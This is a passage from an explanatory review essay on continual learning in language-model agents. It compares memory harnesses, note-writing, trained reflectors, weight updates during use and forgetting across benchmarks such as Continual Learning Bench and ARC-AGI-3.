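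The researchers started from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, its single-attempt success rate rose from 58.2 to 64.6 per cent, and the share of puzzles it solved within 128 attempts rose from 68.0 to 78.4 per cent. On the shopping tasks, single-attempt success fell slightly, but the share solved within 128 attempts rose from 85.4 to 89.2 per cent. That share did not rise when the researchers left the notes in the training contexts.

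In this case, training with the next-token loss turned a model's experience of its own failures into a lasting improvement, but the model first had to use feedback from the environment to find a better action. Researchers must also be able to reset the environment to the moment of the mistake, which is easy with a puzzle but usually impossible with a real customer.

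## Whether models in use improve with experience

An agent usually can't go back and redo the step it got wrong, but it may do better on the next task. To test whether it does, researchers have to separate what the agent gained during use from what it could already do.

### Gain over a fresh start

In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues express the difference between a system's score with its history and its score from a fresh start as a share of the room for improvement:

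$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{history}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{fresh}}}.$$

A system that scores 0.40 out of 1 from a fresh start and 0.55 with its history has a gain of 25 per cent, because it improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60.

The benchmark has six tasks, including the database with the obscured layout. In another task, an agent reads 90 radio scans one after another and reports which parts of a band have transmitters. Transmitters stop transmitting for long stretches, so the agent needs to remember earlier scans to list the ones missing from the current scan. Experts in each field checked that the tasks contained something to learn.

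These are some of the average gains, all with frozen weights:

| What the system carries forward | Model | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 |
| History, summarised when it gets long (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 |
| Stored memories, retrieved when relevant (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 |
| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 |
| Full history in the context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 |
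| Notes the model writes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 |
| Notes the model writes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 |
| A playbook updated after each item (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 |
| Notes the model writes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 |
| Full history in the context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 |

Every system improved with experience, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible. Keeping the full history beat the playbook, and it beat the notes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notes gained more than the full history, and Mem0 gained as much. These results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. The gain also doesn't closely follow general ability. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 16.4 per cent from its full history.

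The gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65.1 per cent in sales forecasting and 43.6 per cent on the database task. No system learned much from a series of epidemiological studies, where misleading correlations seem to have led the models away from the real pattern. Halfway through the database task, the researchers renamed tables and changed data formats, so some of what the agent had learned became false. Agents often kept their early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong, much as the models in Nam and colleagues' experiments kept repeating planted answers.

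### Working out the rules by acting

Learning is harder when the agent has to decide what to try. In 2024 language models were poor at this. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues described slot machines in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and had the models choose which machines to play. The models explored satisfactorily in only one arrangement, in which GPT-4 reasoned step by step and outside software summarised past results for it.

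ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a much more demanding test of the same ability. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with people playing the game for the first time. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

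At launch, the best model scored 0.51 per cent on the games that the foundation keeps semi-private. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Scores since September depend heavily on what the surrounding software lets the model carry from one move to the next. In the foundation's standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A second set-up uses the developer's own software, which also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's results page and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

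| Model | Notes only (%) | Reasoning kept as well (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the software and what it preserves. This resembles the comparison with a fresh start, except that the weaker condition still includes some memory. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the effect earlier. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

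Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the 99.9 per cent to the software, because the same two settings only tripled the older model's score. Both set-ups fairly test whether a network with frozen weights can learn, since neither trains the network on the game.

The way models solve the games bears on Sutton's argument. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes this explicit. The model writes the game's rules as a program, runs the program against everything it has seen so far, corrects it where the predictions fail, and plans its moves inside it. On the public games this scored 98.98 per cent with two Claude models and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. (They reran any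 game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, which raises the total somewhat.)

A program that predicts the effect of each action, and changes when the prediction fails, is a world model in Sutton's sense. The agent learned it from the consequences of its own actions and stores it as text outside the weights. Sutton can still object that the network hasn't changed, but surprises do have a lasting effect on what the system does within a game.

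Learning of this kind doesn't need one of the largest models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Each agent tried short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remained available when the context filled up. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the competition's paper track with a different approach to memory. Faisal reports that their method keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, which the model can search with code.

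The games are still a limited test. They require only basic knowledge that people share, such as the idea of an object, and people can work them out without having seen them before. An agent has to combine familiar ideas in a new way, whereas Byrnes's linear-algebra experiment concerns a large set of unfamiliar ideas that depend on one another.

### Training a model to write lessons

The models in these systems wrote notes for later tasks without being specifically trained to do so. Two groups have since tried training models to do this, which is close to what Byrnes's opponent proposed.

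*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) uses two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the actor, attempts three or five household or maze-like tasks. The other, the reflector, reads the record of those attempts and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then gets one attempt at each of the new tasks, which are of the same type. Its weights never change. The researchers trained the reflector by reinforcement learning, scoring each set of instructions by how well the actor did when it replayed the earlier tasks.

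They tested the reflector on types of task absent from its training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising good instructions. When the task was to cool an object and put it somewhere, the actor succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time with the initial instructions. It succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time with an untrained reflector that read three episodes at a time, and 49.2 per cent with a trained one. The trained reflector did better than the untrained one in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 3.4 to 12.9 points.

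Each run produced ten sets of instructions. Shalev and colleagues picked the best set and reported its score on the same tasks they had used to pick it. This inflates both reflectors' scores relative to the initial instructions. If all ten sets were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would score about 7.7 points above average. The comparison between trained and untrained reflectors is more reliable because both had ten tries.

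The skill transferred less reliably to a different benchmark. A reflector trained on the maze-like games with five episodes at a time beat the untrained one on four of six household tasks, but one trained with three episodes at a time did worse than the untrained one on all six. The lessons were often simple, such as a suggestion to look for the fridge when an object has to be cooled. The model presumably already had this information, and the lesson indicated when to use it.

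Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, trained one model to do both jobs over a sequence of tasks. In their simplest game, the model must cross a grid without falling into holes, using four buttons labelled A to D. Each button moves it in one direction, but the directions change with every new environment and the model isn't told them. After each task, the model writes a note, which is added to its instructions for the next task. Training rewards each note according to the average success on the tasks that follow it.

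The buttons can be assigned to directions in 24 ways, so identifying the right assignment takes only $\log_2 24 = 4.6$ bits, but a model can't get this information by thinking harder. If three of the four squares around the start are holes, three of the four possible first moves will end the game. The model has no notes yet on the first task in a sequence, so that task serves as a built-in control.

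| Success rate (%) | First task | Fourth task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| After training | 45 | 76 | 31 |

Part of the improvement on the fourth task came from better play in general, since performance on the first task improved too. But the difference in performance between the two tasks roughly tripled, which is good evidence that training taught the 8-billion-parameter model to learn more from its own attempts.

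Scores also rose on tasks in a simulated computer terminal, which was not used in training, but the model did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones. The tasks had little in common, so notes from earlier ones were of little use. Chen and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model harder problems, such as inferring the equation that governs a physical system from samples of its behaviour. On one problem, finding low-penalty routes across a grid with hidden penalties, the original model did worse when it had its own notes. After training, it improved over the sequence and came close to the performance of Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model running at low reasoning effort.

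In these experiments, the model's weights changed only during training. Reinforcement learning taught the model to write useful notes, but the content of those notes came from its experience in the new environment. However, a note on what four buttons do fits in one line, so these results don't show whether a model could use notes to learn a subject that takes a student weeks.

### What the AI proofs show about new concepts

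Mathematics is a better place to look for deep new knowledge than puzzle games. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers cite two proofs from 2026. OpenAI proved a result about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Before either proof, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines.

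No one had written these proofs before, so the models can't have memorised them. Byrnes accepted that models might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in a minute, but the best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. The proofs are strong evidence against any version of his argument that limits models to small steps beyond their training data.

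They are weaker evidence about whether models can form concepts, because a defender of Byrnes could answer that the models combined existing ideas in an extremely long search. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team says AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The team is planning a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for what it calls the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas.

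But it is hard to distinguish inventing a concept from combining old ones. One can define an eigenvector using only multiplication and addition, yet it is still a new concept to someone who has never seen it, and it is valuable because it helps with many other problems. A fairer test would therefore be to find intermediate ideas in the proofs, give them to a fresh copy of the model, and check whether it can solve related problems that it can't solve without them. If it could, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's practical claim about released models. A finished proof alone doesn't provide that comparison, and in the case of the Riemann hypothesis, some of the ideas may have been Alpöge's.

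All these systems were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the proofs show what trained networks can do, but not that next-token prediction on human text would have been enough. They do make it less plausible that current models owe their abilities mostly to imitation, since it is hard to believe that a base model would write such a proof even in a very large number of attempts.

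GPT-5.6 Sol proved its conjecture the same summer it scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that discarded its reasoning after each move. A model can evidently do original mathematics and still fail to learn a simple game if it can't see its earlier reasoning. This fits the reply to Byrnes that much of a model's ability to learn comes from what it writes down.

### Updating the weights during use

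The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) distinguishes methods that change a model's weights from methods that change the software around it, such as its memory, stored skills or instructions. The most direct way to change the weights is to fine-tune the model on a record of its experience. This can damage what the model had already learned, as Javed warned.

Self-distillation fine-tuning, which Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is meant to reduce that damage. It uses one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model sees a question $x$ together with a demonstration $d$ of how to answer it. As the student, it sees only the question. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. With $v$ running over the possible next tokens, one form of the loss at each position is

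$$-\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x, d)\,\log p_\theta(v \mid x).$$

Training then changes each token's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the demonstration raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.2 to 0.9, the score rises in proportion to the difference, 0.7. Where the demonstration doesn't affect the prediction of the next word, the difference is zero and that prediction doesn't change the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the score of every token in the recorded text, including phrasing unrelated to the lesson, which may be one reason it causes more forgetting.

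Test-time training updates a model's weights while it processes its input. As in pretraining, the targets are the next tokens in the text. In the simplest form, the model predicts a stretch of the document, a program computes the next-token loss and adjusts some of the weights, and the model continues through the document with the adjusted weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that attention can imitate gradient descent on the context, whereas test-time training actually performs it. Some versions undo the changes after each input, so the updates help with a long document but don't carry over to the next one.

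A third method, Cartridges, keeps the main network frozen and trains a small component to replace a long context. The developer attaches the component when a task requires that material.

All these methods change the model's weights based on how its predictions differ from a text or from those of a better-informed copy of itself. An outer program, not the model, selects the experience, decides when to train on it, runs the update and decides whether to keep the result. These methods show that a model can keep learning through next-token prediction after release. But a system that managed its own learning, as Sutton wants, would have to make the outer program's choices itself, and make them well.

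### Forgetting in prompts and in weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on three unrelated subjects in turn, with 500 examples for each. The subjects were using software tools, answering questions about financial reports, and biology. After each stage, they tested the model on all three.

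Forgetting also affects methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. The worst case was GEPA, which repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps the best version. It raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but after the biology stage new instructions had replaced the old ones and nearly all of that gain was gone. Only a version of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

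The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, after the model's training data ended. The model had to learn the changed facts and keep the unchanged ones. The researchers scored answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer that runs from 0 to 1:

- GEPA learned the most. Its score on changed facts reached 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 over the three stages.
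- With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to about 0.15.
- Reinforcement learning on question-and-answer pairs improved the score on changed facts by 1.6 points on average and didn't trade it off against unchanged ones.
- Cartridges and test-time training protected the unchanged facts best, but the model hardly learned the new ones.

The poor result for self-distillation is weak evidence against the original method, in which the teacher has the new material in its context. In this study, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which had not been given the new fact. Training the student to match that teacher helps preserve old knowledge that is still right, but when a fact has changed, it pushes the student back towards the outdated answer.

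A third test also shows the value of a conservative teacher. The model learned to predict whether a company's shares would rise after its annual report, training on one year's reports after another. The signal is weak and noisy, but self-distillation raised accuracy on later years from near 50 per cent to about 62. The methods that rewrite prompts got worse on later years, as did reinforcement learning, probably because a noisy reward often reinforces wrong answers.

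In the last test, an agent carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the results of earlier ones. A playbook of lessons raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning the smaller model on a stronger agent's successful records raised its success from zero to 40.0 per cent, but this shows imitation more than learning from its own experience. Neither method got far above zero on ten-step chains.

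These facts and routines are mostly what Byrnes calls information. Giving a model the name of a new officeholder is quite different from giving it a field of mathematics, so the Wikipedia test can't replace his linear-algebra experiment.

### Are notes enough?

This evidence may mean that developers don't need to change a model's weights during use. Models with good records of their own work now learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. Notes also take little compute to write, and a person can read and correct them. Anything that requires changing the weights can wait for the next version, which developers can train on records from earlier versions. Next-token training would then build that experience into the weights some months later.

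The other reading is that a context window is too small to hold long experience as text. An agent that produces 50,000 tokens an hour fills a context of a million tokens in 20 hours. After that it has to summarise or search its earlier text, and summaries can lose a lot. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent from its full history but only 7.8 per cent from its own notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of the settings it covers. Some skills may also be hard to put into words, such as walking, which the people in Javed's example had to relearn.

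Which reading is right probably depends on how long the work lasts. For tasks that take hours or days, notes and a long context already work well, and training models to write better notes should improve results further. For years of work in one field, the case for changing weights is stronger, but it rests more on argument than on results. Continual Learning Bench tested strong models but not weight updates. The comparison that did include weight updates used a small model with its reasoning turned off, and small models may benefit less from notes than from fine-tuning. The two approaches can also be combined, as when Chen and colleagues trained a model's weights so that it would write notes worth keeping.
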